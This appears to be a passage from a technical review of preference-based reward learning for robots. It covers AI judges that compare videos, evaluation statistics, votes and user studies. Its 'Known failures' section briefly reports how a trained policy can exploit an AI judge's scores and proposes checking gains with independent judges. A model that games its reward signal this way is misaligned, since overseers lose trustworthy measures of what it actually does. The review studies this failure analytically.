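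Training policies on the simulated rater's labels for the crowd's clips from late rounds could separate these causes. The researchers had the simulated rater relabel the crowd's clips in every round to count how often their answers matched, but they trained policies on those labels only for the first round. If training on the relabelled late clips closed the gap, the cause would be people's answers; otherwise it would be the clips.

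The researchers attribute the early lead to ties. When two robots are both flailing on the floor, the simulated rater still picks a winner, even if the totals are 3.1 and 3.0. The reward network is then trained to fit a difference that hardly matters, which a tie would avoid. This explanation is plausible and would be easy to test by giving the simulated rater B-Pref's tie rule, but the study used only the perfect rater.

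Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated raters are good enough for developing methods and comparing their parts, but that final results may not carry over to people. That seems right for this robot, but the study used only one learning method, so it can't show whether simulated raters rank competing methods as people would.

### How an AI model compares two videos

A simulated rater needs the true reward, which a physical robot in a kitchen doesn't have. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, needs only the video and a description of the task. The prompt that Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, use for robot videos works as follows:

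1. The model receives frames from both videos and an instruction, such as putting an onion in a pot.
2. It describes what the robot did in the second video and how things ended, and then does the same for the first.
3. It compares them by asking whether the robot handled the right object, put it in the right place and met the other requirements. The final state matters most. Smoothness, efficiency and side effects count only if both videos end similarly.
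4. It answers with a letter for the first video, the second or a tie, and may call a tie only if it finds no meaningful difference.

A program can then treat the letter like a contractor's key press. It fits a reward function to many such answers with the usual loss, and the robot trains on that function.

Models may favour a video because of its position in the prompt. A simple way to counter this is to repeat the question with the videos in reverse order and combine the answers, as Wang and colleagues do. Suppose a model gives video A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The average, 0.7, removes the advantage of coming first, as long as that advantage is the same size in both orders. This method requires twice as many calls to the model.

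Yufei Wang, Zhanyi Sun and colleagues introduced RL-VLM-F, an early method of this kind, in 2024. It used two general-purpose models, Gemini Pro and GPT-4V, without training them on robot data, and fitted a separate reward for each task. The models compared single frames, which can show whether a drawer is open but not whether the robot slammed it.

### VLP: labels from staged robot runs

In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model specifically to compare videos of robot arms. They used Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated arm tasks, and kept five for testing. For each task they recorded expert runs, runs that stopped halfway through the task, and runs of random movement. They based the labels on how they had made each run, so nobody had to watch the videos to label them.

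The training set contained three kinds of comparison. When both videos and the instruction came from the same task, the more skilled run won. When both videos came from one task and the instruction came from another, the videos tied. When the videos came from different tasks, the one that matched the instruction won, even if it showed random movement and the other showed an expert. The model scores each video separately, so the order of the videos can't affect their scores.

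Liu and colleagues report that the model's answers matched those of a perfect simulated rater 97.4 percent of the time on the five test tasks. This figure measures agreement with the true reward, not with people. The test tasks come from the same collection of expert, halfway and random runs, which are much easier to tell apart than two competent attempts.

The researchers then trained policies on 100 labels per task, using stored recordings. The table gives average success over the five tasks.

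| Learning method | Simulated rater | VLP |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a reward, then train on it | 63% | 71% |
| Inverse preference learning | 55% | 58% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 78% | 84% |

Oddly, a model trained to imitate good labels did better than the labels themselves. Liu and colleagues suspect that the true reward describes some of the tasks badly. On the button-pressing task, 7 percent of VLP's labels differed from those based on the true reward, and success with the first method rose from 73 to 90 percent. Asking a few people about the disputed pairs would have tested this idea directly. Without that check, another possible explanation for the gain is that policies trained on so few labels are sensitive to small changes in them.

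The researchers also changed the instructions to name the wrong colour for an object, and the model's accuracy on comparisons within a task stayed at 97 percent. They call this strong generalisation, but it also suggests that colour has little effect on the model's judgements, which would be a serious fault if a red cup and a blue cup stood on the same table.

### Robometer: learning from failed attempts

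Liang and colleagues automated comparisons on a much larger scale. Their million trajectories come from 21 kinds of robot and from videos of people, and include failed attempts, which earlier reward models mostly couldn't use. A successful run is easy to label as 30 percent complete after 30 percent of its length, but a failed run may make progress and then lose it. Comparisons avoid this problem because they only require ranking the failure below a success.

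The training pairs include failed and rewound runs, as well as videos of different tasks, where the model has to pick the video that matches the instruction. The researchers show eight frames of each video so that the model can't use length as a clue to quality, and they randomize the order of the two videos. The model learns to predict which video in each pair is better, the robot's progress at each frame and whether the task is complete.

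During robot training, the model scores one video at a time, and the robot uses the predicted progress as its reward. The comparisons therefore affect the reward only by changing how the model predicts progress. To measure this effect, Liang and colleagues collected new runs in six settings that weren't in the training data and used the model to rank failed, mediocre and successful runs of the same task. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

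| Training | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order, if none tie |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 66% |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed runs | 0.54 | 77% |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed runs | 0.64 | 82% |

This is good evidence that comparisons improve a reward model even when no person makes them. But the researchers based the correct order in this test on how well each run had gone, and didn't ask raters which of two successful runs they preferred.

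The strongest evidence for Robometer comes from physical robots. In the test where Robometer raised a policy's success from 20 to 85 percent, the policy reached 55 percent with RoboReward, an earlier model that scores progress from 1 to 5. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20 to 70 percent, while RoboReward left it at 20.

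Each figure comes from 20 trials. The improvement from 20 to 85 percent is very unlikely to be luck, but the difference between 17 successes and RoboReward's 11 could be (p is about 0.08 by Fisher's exact test). Robometer also detected when an attempt had succeeded, so no person had to judge that, but someone still had to put the objects back.

Liang and colleagues note that their model has no data on contact forces or how firmly the gripper holds an object, so it may not detect a poor grasp until the object slips. They add that it may miss rare kinds of failure or lose information about important events from early in a long task.

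### TrustRoboReward: agreement with people

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, label 181,692 training examples. In 44,528 examples, it compared two robot videos. In the rest, it gave a progress score or assessed answers to questions about a video. The researchers then trained smaller open models to reproduce its labels.

GPT-5-mini's scores contradicted its comparisons in about 20 percent of the pairs, where the video that won the comparison had the lower score. Wang and colleagues trusted the comparisons, because these agreed better with people's judgments, and changed the scores as little as possible to match them. Suppose four videos, from worst to best according to the comparisons, have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the program replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up to get 1, 3, 3 and 5. This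 removes the contradiction, but if the comparison was wrong, it introduces that error into the scores.

Human annotators supplied the test's correct answers. The table lists model sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The last column shows how consistent each model's scores are with its own comparisons, including its assessments of answers.

| Model | Correct comparisons of robot videos | Consistency |
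|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.4% | 68.1% |
| Size 4, original labels | 82.4% | 64.8% |
| Size 4, corrected scores | 83.2% | 71.9% |
| Size 8, original labels | 83.0% | 63.7% |
| Size 8, corrected scores | 80.8% | 73.6% |
| RoboReward, size 4 | 58.3% | 57.3% |
| Size 4, no extra training | 55.8% | 62.2% |

Training on GPT-5-mini's answers accounts for nearly all the improvement in accuracy. Correcting the scores made both models more consistent, but it raised the smaller model's accuracy by less than a point and lowered the larger one's by two. RoboReward's low figure is partly due to the test, since its makers trained it to score single videos.

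An error rate of 17 percent is high for a rater whose mistakes may follow a pattern. On 1,000 other test examples with detailed human ratings, the smaller model's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.55 with people's judgements, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. This result is hard to judge because Wang and colleagues don't report how well two people agree with each other.

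They also used the model's scores as a reward to train a video generator, which takes a starting image and an instruction and produces a video of a robot doing the task. Three people compared its videos with ones from a generator trained on RoboReward's scores, and preferred the new generator's videos in about 69 percent of 68 comparisons. A video of a robot placing a pot can look right even if no real arm could make the movement, so the test provides no evidence about robot performance.

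### Known failures

Wan and colleagues collect several failures of AI judges. The RoboReward team found that leading general-purpose models made serious mistakes on tasks that people judge easily, such as deciding that a failed attempt to open a drawer had succeeded. Another team tested one judge on real and generated videos of the same tasks, and its accuracy differed by eight percentage points between the two. A judge's measured accuracy therefore applies only to the kind of video it was tested on.

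A more serious problem is that researchers usually measure an AI judge's accuracy on ordinary videos, while training pushes a robot towards whatever behaviour scores well, as happened with the learned rewards of Tien and colleagues. Wan and colleagues report that robotics has no shared benchmark for measuring how easily a policy can exploit an AI judge.

One proposed check is to score the first and last versions of a policy with the judge that trained it, and then with a panel of judges that it never trained on. If the training judge's score rises by 0.4 and the panel's by 0.1, only a quarter of the gain appears in the panel's scores. The check would miss any mistake that all the judges share, which is a real risk when one model was trained on another's answers. A few human labels on the latest clips would help catch such mistakes.

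### Which judgements a model can replace

On current evidence, AI models can replace people in many comparisons where one robot clearly got further than the other on a task that can be described in a sentence. The Robometer results on physical robots show that these judgements can be good enough to train on. People can then check a sample of the judgements, especially those about the newest policy, where the model is most likely to be wrong.

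There is much less evidence about comparisons between two competent attempts at the same task. None of these studies tracked how an AI rater's agreement with people changed as a policy improved, which is when the crowd and the simulated rater diverged. Newer models may well do better than GPT-5-mini on such pairs, so this limit may not last.

Other limits come from missing information, and a more capable model would not remove them. Contact force is as hard for an AI rater to judge from video as for a person. A task description also leaves out personal preferences. The prompt in *TrustRoboReward* treats the way a robot works as a tie-breaker, so a robot that handles toast with its fingers would beat one that uses a spatula and drops it. Some people would choose the other robot, and the model can't determine which one a particular person would prefer unless someone asks them.

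## Measuring success: task scores, videos and votes

Researchers still have to check whether a trained robot does what people wanted, regardless of whether people, programs or AI models supplied the labels. In most of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues hid a task's known reward from the learner and then used it to score the policy, which they call quantitative evaluation. New behaviours such as the backflip had no known reward, so they stated the goal in words, judged the robot by eye and published videos. They call this qualitative evaluation.

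Quantitative evaluation assumes that the rater's preferences follow a known reward function. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person always picks the clip with the higher total reward. A policy that satisfies this person should earn a high total reward, ideally almost as high as a policy trained directly on that reward. If the person's preferences don't follow the reward function, the score still measures how well the robot does the benchmark task, which may not be what the person wanted.

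### What a hidden reward can reveal

A hidden reward gives every method the same test. A computer can easily apply it to thousands of episodes, and the result doesn't depend on which episode the researchers chose to film. The scores also help to locate failures. If a policy trained on people's answers scores badly and one trained on the hidden reward itself scores well, the learned reward is probably at fault. If both score badly, the task may be too hard for the learning algorithm.

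Scores also reveal mistakes that other checks miss. The learned rewards of Tien and colleagues predicted the rater's choices almost perfectly, and only the true task measure showed how badly the resulting policies performed. Similarly, an ICPL volunteer picked the slower of two running humanoids, and the mistake was detectable only because the simulator had recorded their speeds.

The weakness of task scores is that the method is meant for tasks without a written reward. A good score on a task with a written reward supports claims about tasks without one only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close between running on two legs and running on one, since the robot and the kind of video stay the same. It is much weaker between running and handing someone a knife politely, and even weaker when the raters' instructions restate the benchmark's reward.

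Christiano and colleagues also had to change the benchmark rewards before using them. They removed the torque penalties and replaced early endings with a penalty for falling. These changes make the test fairer, but they prevent direct comparison with other researchers' scores for the same robots.

A score can also reward the wrong thing. The simplest measure of a jump, whether the robot leaves the ground, would have favoured the leg-lifting jumps that a volunteer passed over in Yu and colleagues' ICPL trials. Wan and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which policies that complete more tasks are not safer across benchmarks that check safety separately from task success.

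### One run or the best of several

Christiano and colleagues did only one training run per robot with human labels, compared with five for simulated labels. They also found that training on learned rewards was less stable than training on the true reward, which makes a single run less reliable. Suppose that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between one run and an average of five then has a standard error of

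σ × √(1 + 1/5) = 1.10σ

A gap must be about 2.1σ to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level, where σ is the standard deviation of scores between runs. With five runs on each side, the standard error would be 0.63σ, and a gap of about 1.2σ would be enough. Four more runs with human labels for each of the eight robots would have taken 22,400 labels, which would have cost about $160 at the 0.7 cents per label that the researchers estimated for Atari games.

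Reporting only the best of five runs, as Yu and colleagues did, causes a different problem because it favours erratic methods. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A steady method with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 then has an expected best score of 11.2, compared with 12.5 for an erratic method with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. The erratic method looks better, although a single run of it will usually produce a worse robot.

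In ICPL, even a single policy's score is a maximum, the highest of the values measured at regular intervals during training. The videos showed the policy at the end of training, so the score and the video may come from different versions of it.

### What a demonstration video establishes

Besides the backflip and the one-legged run, Christiano and colleagues taught an agent to stay level with other cars in the racing game Enduro instead of passing them. After about 1,300 queries and 4 million frames, the agent stayed almost exactly even with other cars for "a substantial fraction of the episode", although changes in the background confused it. The researchers themselves supplied the labels and presented the videos for all three new behaviours.

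The backflip video is good evidence that 900 comparisons can produce a backflip without a hand-written reward, since one success is enough to show that this is possible. Viewers can see for themselves whether the robot turns over and lands on its foot. An untrained policy is also very unlikely to do this repeatedly by luck.

The video can't show how often the method works, because viewers don't know whether other training runs or behaviours failed. They also can't tell whether contractors would have succeeded, since the researchers understood the algorithm and may have given more useful answers. And because the video shows no other method for comparison, it isn't evidence that human comparisons work better than, for example, a rough hand-written reward.

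Some of these gaps would be easy to close, because outcomes can be counted even in a task without a reward function. The researchers could have trained several policies and reported how many flipped, and what share of the flips ended upright. For Enduro, they could have reported the share of time the player spent within one car's length of another car. Such counts may be poor rewards to learn from, since an untrained robot never completes a flip, but they are good tests. The Enduro measure would also have to account for empty roads, because the written instructions accept having no other cars around.

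### ICPL's trials with people

Yu and colleagues used both kinds of evaluation when they tested ICPL, in which a language model writes reward programs and revises them after a rater picks the best and worst videos. They recruited seven student volunteers, aged 19 to 30, through posters on campus. None had worked on the tasks before. Five worked on simulated tasks with a known score, and two worked on the humanoid jump, which has no such score.

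The researchers left out three simple tasks that the language model had solved without feedback, and the robot dog, whose commands were invisible on video. On the remaining five tasks, volunteers judged only from the videos and the task description. For the quadcopter, for example, they checked whether it moved quickly to its final position and stayed steady there. At the end of a run, the volunteer chose a final video from the earlier winners, and the researchers looked up its true score.

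The table gives the best score from five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. Higher scores are better.

| Simulated task | What the score measures | No feedback | Human raters | Simulated rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Minus the distance from its target | −0.041 (0.32) | −0.018 (0.29) | −0.020 (0.09) |
| Ant | Forward progress per step | 9.35 (2.35) | 11.14 (0.37) | 12.04 (1.69) |
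| Humanoid | Forward progress per step | 8.31 (1.63) | 8.39 (0.53) | 9.23 (0.93) |
| Shadow hand | Successful turns of an object in a row | 9.48 (2.44) | 10.74 (0.92) | 13.23 (1.88) |
| Allegro hand | Successful turns of an object in a row | 23.88 (7.91) | 24.13 (6.52) | 25.03 (3.72) |

Yu and colleagues write that human feedback beat no feedback on three of the five tasks, but their results show higher scores with feedback on all five. Perhaps they treated the two smallest relative gains, for the humanoid and the Allegro hand, as ties. The quadcopter's gain of 0.02 is also tiny compared with a spread of about 0.3. Only Ant and the Shadow hand show sizeable gains, and even these are smaller than the standard deviation of the runs without feedback.

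*Extending Test-Time Scaling*, a later paper by the same group (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), repeats the same figures. The main text describes them as averages over five runs, but the appendix describes them as the highest of five. The quadcopter results show that they can't be averages. The quadcopter score is the negative of a distance, so it is never above zero, and five such scores averaging −0.018 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.04. The reported standard deviation is 0.29. If −0.018 is the best of the five, at least one other run must have scored more than 0.5 lower, and the headline score doesn't show that failure.

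The later paper also reports an average improvement of 18.4 percent across the five tasks. More than half of that average comes from the quadcopter, where a reduction in distance from 0.041 to 0.018 counts as a 55 percent improvement. Because the starting distance is so close to zero, the percentage is a poor measure of how well the quadcopter flies.

Reporting only the best of five runs may understate how much human feedback helped on Ant. If scores follow a bell curve, subtracting 1.16 standard deviations from the best score gives a rough estimate of the mean. This estimate is about 10.7 with human feedback and 6.6 without it, a much larger gap than between the best scores, 11.14 and 9.35. For the Shadow hand, the estimates are 9.7 and 6.6. The main benefit of feedback may therefore be preventing bad runs, although five runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well.

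Two other differences between the groups complicate the comparison. In the runs without feedback, the program picked the best policy by its true score, which gave those runs some advantage over the volunteers, who had to choose from videos. But Yu and colleagues report using GPT-4 in the experiments with a simulated rater and the newer GPT-4o in the human trials. The scores without feedback are identical to those from the simulated-rater experiments. If they came from GPT-4, the newer model could account for some of the improvement, including the greater consistency.

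It is also unclear how many people each score represents. Yu and colleagues write that each volunteer had a specific task and did five experiments, but add that there was one experiment "for each task". If one person did all five runs of a task, the standard deviation leaves out differences between people. For example, someone better at judging speed might have trained a faster humanoid.

### The jump vote

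The humanoid jump had no task score, so Yu and colleagues used a vote instead. To get a video for comparison, they had the language model write rewards without feedback in five runs, each with six rounds of six policies, and a volunteer picked the best of the 180 videos. Twenty new volunteers then watched this video and one from ICPL in random order, and seventeen preferred ICPL's.

If people had no preference between the two videos, a result at least this lopsided would be rare:

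p = 2 × (1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.003

The numbers in brackets count the ways 17, 18, 19 or 20 of the 20 people can choose ICPL's video, and doubling them includes equally lopsided results in favour of the other video. The exact 95 percent interval for the share of people who prefer ICPL's video runs from about 62 to 97 percent. The voters were all students aged 23 to 28, so the interval applies to people like them. The vote also measures only a relative preference, so someone could find both jumps unnatural and still choose ICPL's.

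Twenty people voting on one pair of videos are judging those videos, not the methods that produced them. Suppose a new method and an existing one are equally good, and each produces a convincing jump in half of its runs. If researchers pick one video at random from each, there is a 50 percent chance that one shows a good jump and the other a bad one. Nearly all voters will then prefer the good jump, which will come from the new method half of the time. The new method would therefore win by a wide margin a quarter of the time, despite being no better. Recruiting 2,000 voters would not help, because they would all watch the same two videos.

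The losing video in ICPL's vote was the volunteer's favourite among 180, so it was unlikely to be an unusually bad example. How far this rules out luck as an explanation for the vote depends on how rare good jumps are. Suppose the methods are equally good and the winning video was also the best of 180. If 1 policy in 20 jumps well, both sets of videos will almost certainly contain a good jump, and a lopsided vote is unlikely. If only 1 in 180 does, there is a 23 percent chance that ICPL's set contains a good jump and the other set doesn't.

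Readers outside the team cannot tell how many ICPL videos the winning one was chosen from. Two volunteers worked on the task, and the researchers show the reward programs from "a trial that successfully evolved a human-like jump", which suggests that other trials did not. The vote could have been the same even if ICPL had succeeded in only one trial out of ten.

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* gives a different account of what appears to be the same vote, with the same result and the same mix of voters. In this version, the losing method produced 30 reward functions and GPT-4o chose one as the best. Yu and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that language models have difficulty judging reward functions from videos as people do. If this account is right, GPT-4o may have overlooked a better jump among the 30, and the vote would partly compare a human's choice of video with a language model's.

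On either account, the vote is stronger evidence than the backflip video in one respect, because people who had not trained the robot judged the jump against an alternative. The vote shows that ICPL can produce a jump that most of these people prefer to a selected competitor, but not how often it does so.

### Votes on videos, policies and methods

To support a broader claim, researchers have to vary more than the voter. The table shows what a clear majority would be evidence for.

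| What changes from vote to vote | What a clear majority supports |
|---|---|
| The voter | People prefer this video |
| The voter and the episode | People prefer this policy |
| The voter, the episode and the training run | People prefer what this method usually produces |
| All of these, plus the task and the person who trained the robot | The preference holds beyond one task and one teacher |

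For the jump, Yu and colleagues could have taken the final video from each of five ICPL runs and each of the five runs without feedback. Pairing each ICPL video with each no-feedback video gives 25 pairs, so if each of the 20 voters had judged five pairs, every pair could have received four votes. They could then have ranked the ten videos by their share of the votes. There are 252 ways to divide ten videos into two groups of five, so if all five ICPL videos ranked above the other five, the two-sided p-value would be 2/252, or about 0.008. This result would be evidence about the method because the test counts training runs instead of votes.

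The voters need attention too. One person may dislike crouching and mark down every video that shows it, so five votes from this person contain less information than single votes from five people. If every voter gives m votes, and the correlation between two votes from the same person is ρ, the useful number of votes is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 100 votes come from people who each cast five, and the correlation between votes by the same person is 0.3, the effective sample size is 100/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 45 independent votes. This formula accounts only for similarity between votes by the same person. Votes on the same video also resemble one another, so the analysis has to account for both the voter and the run shown in the video.

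Voters should be new to the experiment and should not know which method made which video. Someone who trained the robot may recognise its style, or may miss the same faults in the test that they missed in training. New voters can still be misled by the camera angle, since anyone who watched the simulated hand from the original camera could have thought it was grasping the ball. So the test also needs a new camera angle or, in a simulator, a measurement of contact.

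Researchers should also decide in advance when to stop running trials. Checking for a significant result at five evenly spaced points, and stopping at the first one, raises the risk of a false positive from 5 percent to about 14 percent. Wan and colleagues suggest blind randomised trials with a budget fixed in advance, and sequential tests that remain valid when researchers use the data to choose the next trial or decide when to stop. They also recommend comparing more than averages. Two robots may succeed equally often while one takes much longer, and a test on the full distribution of times to success can detect the difference.

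### Blind comparisons on physical robots

Testing many episodes is harder on physical robots because each episode takes time and someone has to reset the scene. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya and colleagues spread this work over a network of evaluators at seven academic institutions. The evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, run two policies on the same task in a double-blind comparison, and say which did better. A program combines their answers into a ranking.

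The researchers tested seven general-purpose policies in this way. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which describes a later evaluation system, puts the number of comparisons at 612. Atreya and colleagues checked the resulting ranking against a better one, based on exhaustive testing. RoboArena's ranking matched it more closely than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with fixed tasks at a single site.

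This is a much broader sample than the jump vote, because each comparison uses new physical episodes and the rooms, objects and evaluators vary, so a policy can't win just by suiting the conditions in one laboratory. But the evaluators' freedom makes it harder to find out why a policy wins. *RoboColosseum* notes that changing one factor at a time, such as the lighting, is difficult in such an open design. All the results also come from one type of robot, a Franka arm in a standard set-up called DROID.

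Seven policies make 21 pairs, so 612 comparisons give about 29 per pair if they are evenly spread. For two equally good policies, the 95 percent margin of error on 29 votes is about 18 percentage points. Combining all the pairs reduces this uncertainty, because each policy's results against the other five also help to compare the two. The Bradley-Terry formula can combine them, with a number for each policy's quality in place of a clip's total reward. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers of anonymous language models, ranks models this way. *RoboColosseum* plans to save physical trials by concentrating them on the pairs whose order is least certain.

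RoboArena ranks finished policies, which suits someone choosing a policy to install. To compare two training methods, researchers would have to train several policies with each method and enter them all. Otherwise, one method could rank higher because of a single lucky training run, no matter how many evaluators took part.

### Ratings from the people who taught the robot

When a robot is supposed to learn one person's preferences, that person, not a new voter, should judge the result. If someone has taught an arm to keep well away from the stove, another person may reasonably find it too slow. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore asked each participant to judge the result of their own teaching. They ran three studies with a physical WidowX arm in a small kitchen set, where the task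 was to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan.

One method replaces the choice between two runs with a comment on one, such as "move farther from the stove". It first trains networks on pairs of runs and sentences describing how the runs differ. The networks turn a run into a list of numbers φ and a comment into a list ψ. The sum φ + ψ represents an imaginary run with the requested change. The program fits the reward so that this imaginary run scores higher than the real one, using the usual logistic curve. It also assumes that people mention the change they want most, so it gives the requested change a higher reward than the changes in other possible comments.

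In the first study, ten people started from a poor run and improved it with up to ten comments. In the second study, the same ten people taught the arm once with comments and once with comparisons, using 20 queries each time. Half started with comments and half with comparisons, so that practice and tiredness would affect both methods equally. After every five queries, they rated from 1 to 5 the run that the learned reward scored highest. The program chose this run from 32 recorded ones and did not train a new policy.

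Over the whole session, ratings were significantly higher with comments (p < 0.05). Participants also spent 11.3 percent less time per query, even though they had to type, because they watched one run instead of two. In a survey afterwards, they rated comments 23.9 percent higher on average across all qualities. The table shows how many participants found each method satisfactory.

| Quality | Comments | Comparisons |
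|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The same people judged both methods, so a test should look at those who were satisfied with only one of them. For time, either eight people favoured comments and none favoured comparisons, or nine favoured comments and one favoured comparisons. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.02 or less either way. For adaptability, the p-value is between 0.06 and 0.18, depending on how the answers overlap, so that difference could be chance. Comparisons did slightly better on convenience, which makes sense because they need only a click.

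The percentage improvement in survey scores is hard to interpret because it depends on how the researchers number the answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, a rise from 3.2 to 4.0 is 25 percent. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4, the rise would be from 2.2 to 3.0, or 36 percent. Reporting the difference in points, with a margin of error, would avoid this problem.

The second study probably favours comments somewhat, because participants had already practised giving them in the first. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that the first study may have influenced the second. Switching the order of the methods within the second study doesn't remove this advantage. Participants also knew which method they had just used, so someone who enjoyed typing comments may have rated the resulting run more generously.

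The participants themselves could have done a blind test at the end, each watching the runs chosen by their two learned rewards side by side, without labels, and picking the better one. This would also have avoided the need to keep a rating scale consistent. With comments, the average rating fell between the fifth and the tenth query, although the program had more information by then. The researchers suggest that ten people may be too few for a stable average, or that participants became stricter as they watched more runs.

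The third study used ten other people and compared choosing which run to show for comment at random with choosing it by expected information gain. Survey scores were 8.31 percent higher when runs were chosen by information gain, but the difference in ratings was not significant, with reported p-values of 0.33 over the session and 0.22 after the last query. Hirota and colleagues still conclude that the result demonstrates that this selection method is effective. They also give a good reason why the study was unlikely to show a difference. Each person commented on 20 of only 32 runs, so any two selections must share at least eight runs, and two random selections share 12 or 13 on average.
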